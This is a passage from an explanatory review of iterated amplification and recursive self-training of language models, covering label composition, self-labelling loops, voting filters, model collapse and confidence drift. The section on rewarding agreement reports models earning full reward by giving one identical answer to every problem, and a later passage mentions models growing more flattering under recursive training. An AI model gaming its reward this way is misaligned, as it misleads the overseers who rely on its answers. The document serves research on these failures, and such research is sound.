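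The second kind of failure comes from a faulty rule, as in unfiltered addition. The rule, rather than runaway compounding, accounts for nearly all of the fall from 38.0 to 3.2 per cent. It fails when a carry crosses a join between two blocks of digits, which happens about half the time with random blocks. Longer sums have more joins, and with five joins only about 3 per cent of sums have no carry across any of them. Of all the labels for sums of up to 23 digits, 83.5 per cent were wrong, and the rule alone accounted for 83.3 per cent. Faulty labels did damage the model's performance on long sums, but wrong subanswers of the kind that turned 33105 into 337733105 hardly affected the labels.

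The filter removes every sum with a carry across a join. The model still learned to solve such sums, perhaps because it had learned to carry within blocks and could do the same at other positions.

Composition can also fail when every label is correct, if the labels never include some of the answers that harder problems need. In the longest-run task, each composed label is the longer of two runs, so no correct label contains a run longer than those in the initial training strings. Shin and colleagues tested strings in which a run crosses the middle. When that run was three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero, with or without the filter. Such strings are rare, so the average accuracy was still 97.6 per cent.

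Their explanation applies to any set of answers that can't be combined to produce a correct label outside the set. Such a label requires at least one subproblem that already has a correct answer outside the set. If these labels make up 0.1 per cent of the training data, a model that never gives those answers loses only 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy. If there are no such labels, the model loses no training accuracy, and further rounds of the same kind can't correct it.

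A milder form appeared in Bash, where the researchers taught the model 119 commands but left 30 of them out of the pipelines used in training. On pipelines of two to six commands, the model's average accuracy was 88 per cent when it had seen every command in training pipelines, 73 per cent when one command was new to pipelines, and 46 per cent when all were new. This shift in the distribution of questions substantially reduced accuracy even though the model could still write the missing commands correctly when asked for them one at a time.

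### Whether errors multiplied

The grid labels became less accurate as the chains grew, but probably not because each round passed its errors to the next. The researchers built every chain from single rooms, including the 13-room chains in the last round, so the model never had to supply a route through six or seven rooms as part of a longer one. The number of parts in a label increased, but each part stayed as simple as before.

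If the model gets 99.4 per cent of rooms right and its mistakes are independent, it should get 0.994^13, or 92.5 per cent, of 13-room labels right. It got 93.8 per cent right in the main run and averaged 95.3 per cent over three runs, so simple multiplication comes close for the best starting model. The weaker starting models give a better test. The predictions in this table use the share of single-room routes that were wrong in round 1.

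| Single rooms solved at the start | Wrong room routes in round 1 | Wrong 2-room labels, predicted | Wrong 2-room labels, measured | Wrong 13-room labels, predicted | Wrong 13-room labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| 95.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 50.7% | 32.2% |
| 90.4% | 9.2% | 17.6% | 17.5% | 71.5% | 48.5% |
| 79.9% | 21.4% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 95.6% | 77.1% |

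The predictions for two rooms are almost exact, so mistakes in different rooms seem to be independent. The predictions for 13 rooms, which the model labelled only in round 12, are all too high. The simplest explanation is that the model got better at single rooms over the rounds. Its error rate per room would have had to roughly halve to produce the measured figures. This improvement is the opposite of compounding, and it probably happened partly because the model kept practising on single rooms in every round.

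Most of these experiments included practice of this kind. In Bash and MuSiQue, a quarter of each training batch came from the original examples, with reference answers, and the task that ran longest repeated its first examples with true labels. Tying every round to something fixed is called anchoring, and it gives the model a regular source of correction. Addition is an exception, because the current model labelled the short sums it practised on. The filtered labels for addition stayed above 96 per cent correct for all eight rounds, which is some evidence that composition can be stable without repeated correct answers.

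The Bash experiment comes closer to testing compounding. In rounds 2 and 3, the first part of each new label was a pipeline of several commands that the model had written itself, so errors learned in one round could carry into the next. In round 1, 90.6 per cent of two-command labels were correct, which corresponds to about 95.2 per cent per command. At that rate, labels built from single commands would be correct 86.2 per cent of the time with three commands and 82.1 per cent with four. The measured figures were 83.6 and 80.6 per cent, so reusing earlier pipelines apparently lowered accuracy by no more than two or three points.

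Shin and colleagues also give a breakdown of label errors that doesn't match these figures. It puts the error rate at 8.8 per cent for two-command labels and 30.3 per cent, not 19.4 per cent, for four-command labels. Joining single commands would make about 17 per cent of four-command labels wrong, so in this breakdown errors grew much faster than the extra length explains. The results therefore conflict on the task that could best show compounding, and three rounds are too few to distinguish a steady rise from an exponential one anyway.

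In MuSiQue, a wrong answer to one subquestion can change the next, yet label accuracy didn't fall as the questions got longer. In the last round, 36.8 per cent of the largest model's labels were correct even though at least one intermediate answer differed from the reference. Some of these answers differed only in wording. But the model also sees the original question and the source passages again at the final step, so its final answer doesn't depend entirely on the earlier ones and it has a chance to recover from mistakes.

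### From better labels to a better model

Accurate labels help only if the model learns from them. Shin and colleagues prove that the new model's error rate, on the kind of problems that pass the filter, is at most

2ρ + a sampling term + τ,

where τ is the amount by which training falls short of the best possible fit to the labels. The correct answers disagree with the labels only a share ρ of the time. A model that fits the labels as well as possible must therefore disagree with them about that often or less. It can be wrong where it disagrees with a label, and also where it agrees with a wrong one, which gives ρ twice. Training is sure to improve the model if 2(ε + ξ) plus the other two terms is below its current error rate.

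This guarantee covers one round and doesn't rule out compounding. Suppose every problem in the next round has two parts, both drawn from the problems just learned. Each part may be wrong up to 2ρ of the time, so up to 4ρ of the new labels may be wrong, even with unlimited data and a perfect composition rule. With ten parts the limit is 20ρ. Real errors can stay far below these limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

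In the last round of the grid task, 93.8 per cent of the labels for 13-room chains were correct, but the final model solved only 47.0 per cent of such chains in a test. The bound allows this gap because its sampling term is very large for a network with millions of parameters and 15,000 new examples of each length. The test chains also used rooms that the researchers had kept out of the training chains.

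They compared this with the initial model, which solved 76.5 per cent of the 13-room chains when it used the decomposition at test time to answer one room at a time. After twelve rounds of training, the model needed one call instead of 13 but was considerably less accurate. The loss was smaller on Bash, from 94.9 per cent with decomposition to 88.1 per cent for the trained model. These losses didn't carry over into later grid labels because every label started again from single rooms. They would have carried over in a loop that used the trained model's answers to long chains as parts of longer ones.

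Distillation can also remove errors. On the addition task, the initial model with the joining rule got 23.2 per cent of long sums right, and the final model trained on filtered labels got 93.7 per cent. The final Bash model solved 82.6 per cent of six-command test pipelines, although only about 80 per cent of its training labels for four-command pipelines were correct. The comparison is rough because the training and test pipelines differ, but the model doesn't seem to have copied every error. In the earlier notation, f was probably below 1.

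Training on labels that are sometimes wrong can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Shin and colleagues trained a model to apply five operations in turn to a string of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never produced a correct answer, so there was nothing to reward. After brief training on composed labels, 77 per cent of which were correct, it solved 11.5 per cent of test problems, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 19.2 per cent. The rewards depended on knowing the correct final answers, so this method can't be used for questions that nobody can answer.

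### What a supplied decomposition leaves untested

In Shin and colleagues' experiments, the researchers or the dataset supplied the decomposition. The people who wrote the addition filter knew in advance that carries break the joining rule. For a transit plan, no one has a list of the cases where sound answers about cost, safety and travel time combine into a bad recommendation, so the composition error ξ would be unknown, and it might rise as the questions became less familiar.

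The shift in questions was also mild. Each round added one room, two digits or one command, on a schedule fixed beforehand. Only the MuSiQue subquestions and the string operations depended on the model's earlier answers, and even there the model couldn't choose what kind of step came next. None of these experiments tests whether an overseer would ask the right subquestions, notice that one was missing, or change their approach when the subanswers began to look strange. Zhang and Parkes's model split problems itself, but it had learned a single method from correct examples generated by a program.

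In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let a model invent the easier problems. When the model's attempts at a mathematics problem disagreed, it wrote up to three simpler related problems, tried each eight times, and kept up to two that it answered consistently. A fixed copy of the model then read the worked solutions to the simpler problems and scored the attempts of a second copy, which saw only the original problem and was trained to match the scores. Without long reasoning traces, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 54.2 per cent for one model and from 43.6 to 66.3 per cent for a larger one. The gains were about three points when the models used long reasoning traces.

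On average, 77 per cent of the model's attempts at an easier problem gave the most common answer, compared with 54 per cent for the originals. Some of that difference arises because the researchers picked originals on which the model was unsure. Voting was unreliable on those originals. No answer won half of the votes in 28 per cent of cases, and in the rest the winning answer was wrong 31 per cent of the time. In one example, six of eight attempts made the same mistake, and voting among copies can't remove that kind of shared error.

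A model can therefore find useful easier problems without help, at least in mathematics. But Chen and colleagues ran the procedure for only one round and never combined the easier answers into a label. The first copy also didn't solve the original problems more often after reading the worked solutions. Iterated amplification needs a team that does better than the model alone in every round, using subproblems that the overseer has chosen.

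## Experiments in which a model labels its own harder problems

A model can also label harder problems without splitting them up. It answers them directly, trains on its own answers and then tries harder problems still. Shin and colleagues' direct labels for grid routes were all wrong from the first round, but other models have sustained this process for dozens of rounds.

Training a model on its own labels is older than language models. In 2020, an image classifier called Noisy Student learned from its own pseudo-labels on a very large pool of unlabelled photographs and beat the best earlier results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The same year, Arazo and colleagues studied a danger of this method that they called confirmation bias. A network that trains on its own wrong pseudo-labels becomes more confident in them, which makes the mistakes harder to filter out by confidence.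 Unlike the problems below, the pictures in that work did not get harder from round to round.

### How far the models got

Lee and colleagues trained networks of 14 million parameters on 2 to 5 million correct examples of a task. In each later round, the latest model answered 50,000 slightly harder problems, and training continued on these answers and the earlier data, including the original correct examples.

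| Task | Range with correct labels | Result without a filter | Result with the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units digit first | 16 digits | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits | Not needed |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 symbols | Over 120 symbols | Not needed |
| Addition, usual digit order | 10 digits | Collapse within 10 rounds | Over 98% accuracy up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 by 6 after 7 rounds | Nearly perfect up to 9 by 9 after 31 rounds |
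| Shortest path in a maze | 9 steps | Collapse | 30 steps |

Digit order matters because of carrying. If the model writes the units first, each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit may depend on a carry that starts at the far right, so a longer sum is harder at every position.

When Lee and colleagues went straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 multiplication, the model did badly, so they lengthened one number by one digit at a time. Later rounds could take larger steps. In addition and copying, the number of extra digits or symbols the model could handle with over 99 per cent accuracy grew roughly linearly with the number of rounds. By increasing the step size accordingly, they reached 10-by-10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, they chose the steps by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, which nobody could do in a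 loop without labels.

The models seem to have learned something close to the real rule for addition. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so the researchers built test sums with up to 20 carries in a row. A model that had labelled its own sums of up to 19 digits stayed nearly perfect on these when it wrote the units first, and got 80 per cent of the hardest ones right when it wrote the digits in the usual order.

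### The error avalanche

In the runs that failed, the model's answers to sums of n + 1 digits were usually less accurate than the n-digit labels it had just trained on. Those answers became the next labels, which led to the same kind of error avalanche that ended Zhang and Parkes's run.

To find out how many labeling errors make accuracy crash, Lee and colleagues put mistakes into the labels for units-first addition at round 5 or round 20, then ran the loop for five more rounds. Accuracy crashed only when the number of mistakes passed a certain level, which was higher at round 20 than at round 5. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one, which these models also produce by themselves, did more damage than random numbers of the right length.

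In a separate test after eight rounds, the researchers replaced some of the labels for 19-digit sums with random numbers, and the model still performed well when 80 per cent of them were random. Models that trained on their own labels did worse than models that trained on equally inaccurate labels with random errors. This is probably because random errors have no pattern to learn, whereas habitually dropping a digit is a simple rule. If so, the share of errors that distillation copies (f in the earlier formula for the loop) would be close to zero for random errors and much higher for systematic ones. These experiments therefore can't establish a single tolerable error rate.

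The models also showed a form of confirmation bias. Lee and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had labelled wrongly fell further with each round of training. Yet the same model could still learn to solve longer sums, apparently treating the wrong labels as exceptions. Memorising a mistake causes compounding only if the mistake also affects new problems.

The researchers trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits and had each one label between 10,000 and a million 11-digit sums. For models that started below 98 per cent accuracy on 11 digits, training on larger self-labelled sets lowered accuracy on both 11 and 12 digits. The better models showed no clear pattern.

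### What the two filters remove

Lee and colleagues used two filters, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. The length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch, because models working beyond their range tend to leave out digits or steps. This was enough for addition with digits in the usual order, but it works only where harder problems are known to have longer answers.

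The other filter is a vote. The researchers trained five models in parallel from different random starting points and kept a multiplication label only if at least four of them agreed. For 5-by-6 multiplication, the models were right 31 per cent of the time on average, but 93.3 per cent of the labels that passed the vote were correct. On the mazes, a vote among three models worked about as well as a program that checked that each move was legal and the path ended in the right place.

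Voting worked best when the models made different mistakes. When all five trained on the same self-labelled examples, they did less well on harder problems than when each trained on its own set. Using the same original examples for all five made little difference. A single model trained on five times as many self-labelled examples, without voting, did worse than one trained on the normal amount. These results support Christiano's hope that voting can remove errors, but the copies he has in mind all come from one model. The mistakes of five separately trained models differ more, so voting can remove more of them, but training five models takes five times as much compute.

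### Models that write their own questions

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a program produced the problems. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model write them too. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger earns the most reward for questions on which about half of the Solver's attempts agree with the Solver's most common answer. The Solver then trains on that answer as the pseudo-label. Both copies keep changing, so the Solver's ability directly affects the next D_t.

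A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by about 6.5 points over three iterations, then fell in the fourth. The table shows this model's results, with Gemini, another language model, judging the labels. It also includes a version in which one model had both roles.

| Iteration | Correct labels, two models | Benchmark score, two models | Correct labels, one model | Benchmark score, one model |
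|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

A separate check, using GPT-4o as the judge and 200 questions per iteration, put label accuracy at 79, 69 and 63 per cent over the first three iterations. The two judges' figures differ, but both show accuracy falling.

Part of this fall came from harder questions. The Solver from the first iteration got 59 per cent of the first set of questions right and 47 per cent of the third. The Solver from the third iteration got 50.5 per cent of the third set right, a slight improvement. The drop in the benchmark score at the fourth iteration is more worrying, because the benchmark questions stay the same. Huang and colleagues didn't train a second Solver on correct labels for the same questions, so the gap e_t − c_t is unknown.

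Wrong labels don't fully explain when the decline begins. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first iteration, when 70.6 per cent of its labels were correct, but the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8 per cent were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety or amplifies a model's existing biases. Not every system of this kind declines so early, however. *MM-Zero* (2026) applied the idea to a model that answers questions about images, and its average accuracy was still rising at the fifth iteration.

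R-Zero's question filter adds to the problem. It keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 of the Solver's 10 attempts give the most common answer. This removes hopelessly unclear questions, and scores fell without it. But it also removes questions on which 8 or more attempts agree, which are the most likely to have correct labels and are the kind that Lee and colleagues' vote kept. A loop that selects questions at the edge of a model's ability will tend to select those where the model's labels are least reliable.

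### How far self-labelling falls short

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared labels a model made itself with correct ones. They used puzzles in which each person in a group either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which people are liars. Puzzles with more people are harder. The model wrote several solutions, judged them itself, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. In the comparison runs, a program checked the solutions against the known answer instead.

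Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scored 31.0 per cent on puzzles with two to eight people before this training. Qi and colleagues trained it first on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five, and tried both kinds of judgement at each stage.

| Judge in round 1 | Judge in round 2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | No second round | 40.7% |
| Correct answers | No second round | 46.6% |
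| The model | The model | 44.8% |
| Correct answers | The model | 48.0% |
| The model | Correct answers | 53.3% |
| Correct answers | Correct answers | 53.3% |

This is one of the few direct measurements of the gap that defines compounding. The gap grew from 5.9 points after one round to 8.5 after two. The other rows show that when the model judges its own work in round 2, a self-judged first round leaves it 3.2 points lower than a first round on correct answers (44.8 against 48.0). So about half of the 5.9 points carried over, and the second round added another 5.3. In the earlier formula, m would be about 0.5, and the gap would level off near 12 points if later rounds behaved the same way. When correct answers were available in round 2, none of the first-round gap remained.

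These results look more like each round adding new error than multiplying earlier error, but the evidence is limited. It covers only two rounds, results varied by about two points between repeated tests, and the figures are the best from several settings of the model's judging threshold. Gains also seemed not to compound in three self-judged rounds on the easy puzzles alone, where accuracy rose to 40.7, 43.3 and then 44.1 per cent as the improvement tapered off.

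Larger models did better. A 12-billion-parameter model that criticised and revised its own solutions reached 52.8 per cent through self-training, compared with 53.6 per cent after one round of training on correct answers. The 1-billion-parameter model started at 7.8 per cent and never got above 8.4, and its revisions often made correct solutions wrong. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of roughly 30 per cent for self-training to work. Their three models started at 7.8, 31.0 and 47.5 per cent, so the minimum could be well below 30, and it probably differs between tasks. R-Zero raised one model's mathematics average from 26.6 to 29.3.

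The gains were smaller on problems other than the puzzles. After training on 20,000 varied reasoning problems, many without a checkable answer, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on another, and lost 0.2 on a third. On the puzzles, self-training raised the share that a model solved at the first attempt but hardly changed the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts, which means the model became more reliable at solving puzzles it could already solve.

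### Rewarding agreement

Many of these methods use reinforcement learning to reward a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts give. At first this helps, because a capable model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. But the reward is highest when all attempts agree, even if they are wrong. A model can therefore earn full reward by giving the same final answer to every problem. Prolonged training on many new problems can lead to this, with accuracy collapsing suddenly after steady gains. With only a few dozen problems, training tends to stabilize instead, because the reward can't increase once all the attempts at each problem agree.

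The vote also fails on some problems that the model could solve. Yu, in *RESTRAIN*, points to the large gap between how often at least one of 64 attempts is right and how often the majority answer is right. When only a minority of attempts are right, training suppresses the correct answer. According to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this loss becomes irreversible once the majority has settled on a wrong answer, and the model loses more problems this way than it truly learns.

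In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using its own majority answers as labels. They ran the experiment three times with the same problems in the same order. All three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, one after a single update, one after two and one after three. In one run, the labels alone would have suggested that training was going well just before the collapse. The majority answers rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent correct and the model's attempts agreed with one another more, while the share of test answers that ran on until they hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

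### How much progress survives a control

Xu and colleagues mainly worry that apparent progress can be noise. They put an untrained copy of the model through the same tests as the trained ones. When this copy tried each of 200 problems once and then took the test again, it seemed to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. Much of the difference came from how the computer grouped requests together. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the untrained copy also seemed to "expand" its abilities. It solved 7 of 25 problems that it had failed 128 times in the earlier test, but it solved each of them only once, by luck.

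A stricter test compares the model's results on each problem with 1,408 attempts by the untrained model. It shows no change when the model has not trained. The table gives results for 60 AIME problems after three rounds. The rare problems are the 22 that the untrained model solved five times or fewer.

| Source of the training examples | Runs | Change in accuracy, points | Problems improved | Rare problems improved |
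|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions that match the majority answer | 3 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions that match the correct answer | 1 | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Solutions by a stronger model | 3 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |

Some progress from self-training therefore remains, but it is small, varies between runs, and occurs almost entirely on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Filtering by the correct answer didn't change this, because a filter can only choose among solutions the model has already produced. On the 10 problems the untrained model never solved, even the stronger model's advantage was too small to be statistically significant.

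Self-training also caused losses that average accuracy doesn't show. On 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time, the version trained only on correct solutions gained 5.6 points in average accuracy but lost 106 problems that the model had usually solved before. The majority-vote version lost 88. Without self-training, the model would appear to lose about 8. Choosing problems this way makes such losses unusually easy to see, so these counts don't measure the normal rate of forgetting.

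These results cover one model, three rounds and a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. They still cast doubt on gains of two or three points reported without a control, but not on the results for long sums, because a model could not add 100-digit numbers correctly almost every time by luck.

### Why some runs continue and others crash

A smaller step makes the first labels more accurate. Nearly all the labels in Lee and colleagues' long runs were correct, while R-Zero began with about three quarters correct and lasted a few iterations. Theorems on gradual shift also support small steps. Even so, high starting accuracy wasn't enough for addition in the usual digit order, where the model's mistakes followed a pattern it could learn. Removing the short answers let that training succeed over sixty rounds instead of collapsing within ten.

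The filters that worked all used something the model could not easily imitate, such as a known fact about how long the answer should be or the judgement of a separately trained model. Agreement among a single model's own attempts is a weaker filter, and it becomes weaker still if the model is rewarded for agreement. *CoEvo* (2026) trained a model to trace the causes of industrial faults and illnesses, normally using expert rules to check its reasoning. When a vote among the model's own attempts replaced the rules, 78.8 per cent of its reasoning paths were correct, compared with 88.3 per cent when a trained scoring model did the checking and 85.6 per cent when only half of the rules were available in training.

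The benefit of an outside check doesn't always appear early. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model sets itself programming tasks and a computer checks its answers by running the code. Huang and colleagues compared it on mathematics with R-Zero, which has no such check, and R-Zero scored higher after three iterations (49.9 to 46.4 for the 4-billion-parameter model). But Absolute Zero practised on code and R-Zero on mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about the check itself. Qi and colleagues' puzzles are better evidence because only the judge of the solutions differed, and there one round with correct answers made up for the earlier round without them.

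Iterated amplification would have to meet these conditions on questions such as transit plans. A designer has no measure of difficulty for these questions like the number of digits, and so could increase the difficulty too much in one step without knowing it.

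## What repeated training on a model's own output does to its content, confidence and dispositions

Most research on recursive training studies a simpler loop than iterated amplification. A model produces text, images or answers, a new model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The tasks never get harder, nobody breaks questions into parts, and no overseer improves the answers before the next model trains on them. This is close to distillation alone, so any damage must come from the copying rather than from unfamiliar questions.

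These loops can't show how accurate composed labels would be on harder problems, or how many mistakes an overseer would repair. But researchers have used them to measure more than accuracy. A model can keep its test score while it forgets rare cases, becomes overconfident or grows more flattering, and these changes matter once an overseer depends on the model.

### How copying loses rare cases

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Early on, models lose information about rare cases. Later, they produce data that have little in common with the original and often much less variety. The researchers give three causes: each round uses a finite sample, the model may be too limited to represent the data, and training may not find the best fit.

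Repeatedly training a model on finite samples of its own output can, by itself, reduce the variance of that output. Suppose the original data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the model is an estimate of the curve's mean and variance. In each round, 100 numbers are drawn from the current curve, which is then replaced by a new curve fitted to them. The best-fit variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. The numbers lie slightly closer to that mean than to the true mean of the curve they came from, so the estimate is 1 per cent too low on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, of the original.

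Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The expected variance now stays constant, because very large variances in a few runs offset the shrinkage in most others. In a typical run, about 36 per cent of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. Changes from round to round multiply, so a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the variance.

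Larger samples slow the process. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds before the variance becomes negligible grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per round, the loss in the example would take about a million rounds.

They also studied a model that is only a table of word frequencies. If a word appears λ times in the original text, the chance that it is still in use after k rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds. For a word that appeared once, the lower bound after ten rounds is under 10 per cent.

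In iterated amplification, a rare kind of subquestion could disappear in the same way if the model writes its own training questions and each round uses a limited number of them. The questions would then no longer cover everything the overseer needs to ask, even if the average answer remained good.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and trained the next model on the continuations. Later models produced more and more text to which the first model would have given a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. They also became worse at predicting real articles, but only slightly when each round included a random 10 per cent of the original data. The researchers generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random,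 which may explain some of the lost variety.

### What changes when the old data stay

The theorem about the normal distribution assumes that each round discards all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on a large collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model was trained either on that collection alone or on it combined with all earlier data.

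When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting real stories. By the eighth round, one model was writing made-up words such as "possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the models predicted real stories as well as before or slightly better.

The paper explains the difference with a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. It labels the same T examples for its successor, and random noise with variance σ² is added to every label. If the new labels replace the old ones, the nth model's error is

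σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If the labels accumulate, the error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.65 times that of the first model. When round i adds its labels, they make up 1/i of the data, so their noise moves the weights by only 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which each round replaces all the old data with a larger synthetic set. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

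| Model | New labels replace old ones | Only new labels, in growing numbers | All labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Generating more data helps, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds, but in this case keeping the old labels is the only step that limits the error.

The share of original data can shrink toward zero and still remove the model's discrepancy from the source, if it shrinks slowly enough. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) describes a loop in which a share α_t of each round's data comes from the original source and the rest from the current model. Each round multiplies the remaining discrepancy by 1 − α_t. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the discrepancy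 shrinks to zero because the shares add up to infinity. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains permanently. This calculation ignores sampling noise, which also has to become small compared with the correction.

The π²/6 limit assumes that the noise averages to zero. Suppose every synthetic round also shifts the labels by the same amount in the same direction. If each model trains on all the labels so far, the shifts add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n by the nth model, a sum that grows without limit. By the hundredth model they total about 4.2 times a single shift, compared with 99 times if new labels replace old ones. Keeping the data therefore slows the growth of a systematic error, such as an overseer always forgetting to carry when adding, but does not stop it.

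Keeping old data also helps only if the data were good. In the first test of iterated amplification, the loop recovered partly because Christiano and colleagues soon discarded old labels, thousands of which were random answers from the untrained model. For the hardest questions, there may be no original human answers to keep.

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test with pictures of faces, the error still rose from round to round with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces generated with accumulation kept broad differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

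### The dispute over what counts as collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some researchers count any rise in error on real data as collapse, while others count only a rise without limit. Others use the term for a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, or the appearance of things that never occur in real data.

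Researchers have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

Even the normal distribution example mixes two effects, a variance that shrinks to zero and a mean that wanders away from its starting point. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected error grows without limit because of the wandering mean, not the shrinking variance.

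A similar difference separates Gerstgrasser and colleagues from *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which concludes that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. That paper assumes that synthetic data come from a different distribution than real data, and finds that this mismatch adds a term to the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume unbiased noise and ask whether the error keeps growing. Both can be right, since the error can be higher than with real data alone and still have a limit. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

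Compounding most nearly means that error keeps rising from round to round. Error that rises and then levels off still does harm, but it doesn't threaten a long loop in the same way. By this standard, the results on accumulated data are fairly reassuring.

Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, predict that training on accumulating web data won't lead to runaway error. They expect some rare content to disappear, but don't know how much or how quickly. They assume that real data will stay available and that developers will get better at filtering. Iterated amplification may be closer to replacing data than accumulating it, because each round's labels for new questions come from the latest team.

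### Why exact imitation changes nothing on average

Suppose a model answers a question with A 70 per cent of the time and with B 30 per cent of the time. If its successor trains on a very large random sample of these answers and copies the proportions exactly, it too will say A 70 per cent of the time. Zenil and colleagues state this in general form. If a successor R learns from samples of a model Q, its expected loss is

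H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) measures the variety in Q's output and D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q. Training can't change the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when R equals Q. Exact imitation therefore makes a model neither better nor worse.

Each training step on a model's own answers leaves the model unchanged on average. If the model's probability for an answer y is p(y), training on y moves the model in the direction that increases log p(y). These movements cancel when averaged over answers drawn from p, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. Drift therefore requires some departure from exact imitation.

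Sampling error is one way a successor can depart from the model that produced its training data. Suppose a model answers A to a question 70 per cent of the time and B the rest. A successor trained on only a few of those answers may see A 80 per cent of the time, or 60. Suresh and colleagues analyse this case. With a fixed number of samples per round, the model eventually gives only one of the two answers, and the chance that this is A is 70 per cent. If A is correct and the model starts out 70 per cent accurate on many such questions, its average accuracy doesn't change, but it ends up always right on about 70 per cent of them and always wrong on the rest. Asking it the same question several times then no longer reveals any uncertainty.

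Selecting among a model's outputs can push its answer probabilities in one direction over repeated rounds. Suppose a model gives answer A 70 per cent of the time and answer B otherwise, and each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A's probability rises to 84 per cent after one round, 97 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after three. Majority voting, beam search and filters all favour some answers over others in a similar way. This raises accuracy on questions where the favoured answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong.

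Drift also comes from imperfect fitting. The successor may be too small to copy its predecessor, or train so long on a few answers that it assigns almost no probability to any others.

In the full loop, amplification departs from imitation by design. The neutrality result implies that distillation doesn't have to damage the overseer's answers, but it doesn't establish how close real training comes to exact imitation.

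### Confidence changes more than knowledge

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured this kind of drift in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The model answered 3,000 factual questions, trained twice on each of its answers, and repeated this with the same questions for a total of five rounds, producing five new models. They tested the original and the new models on 600 multiple-choice questions from a different source, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

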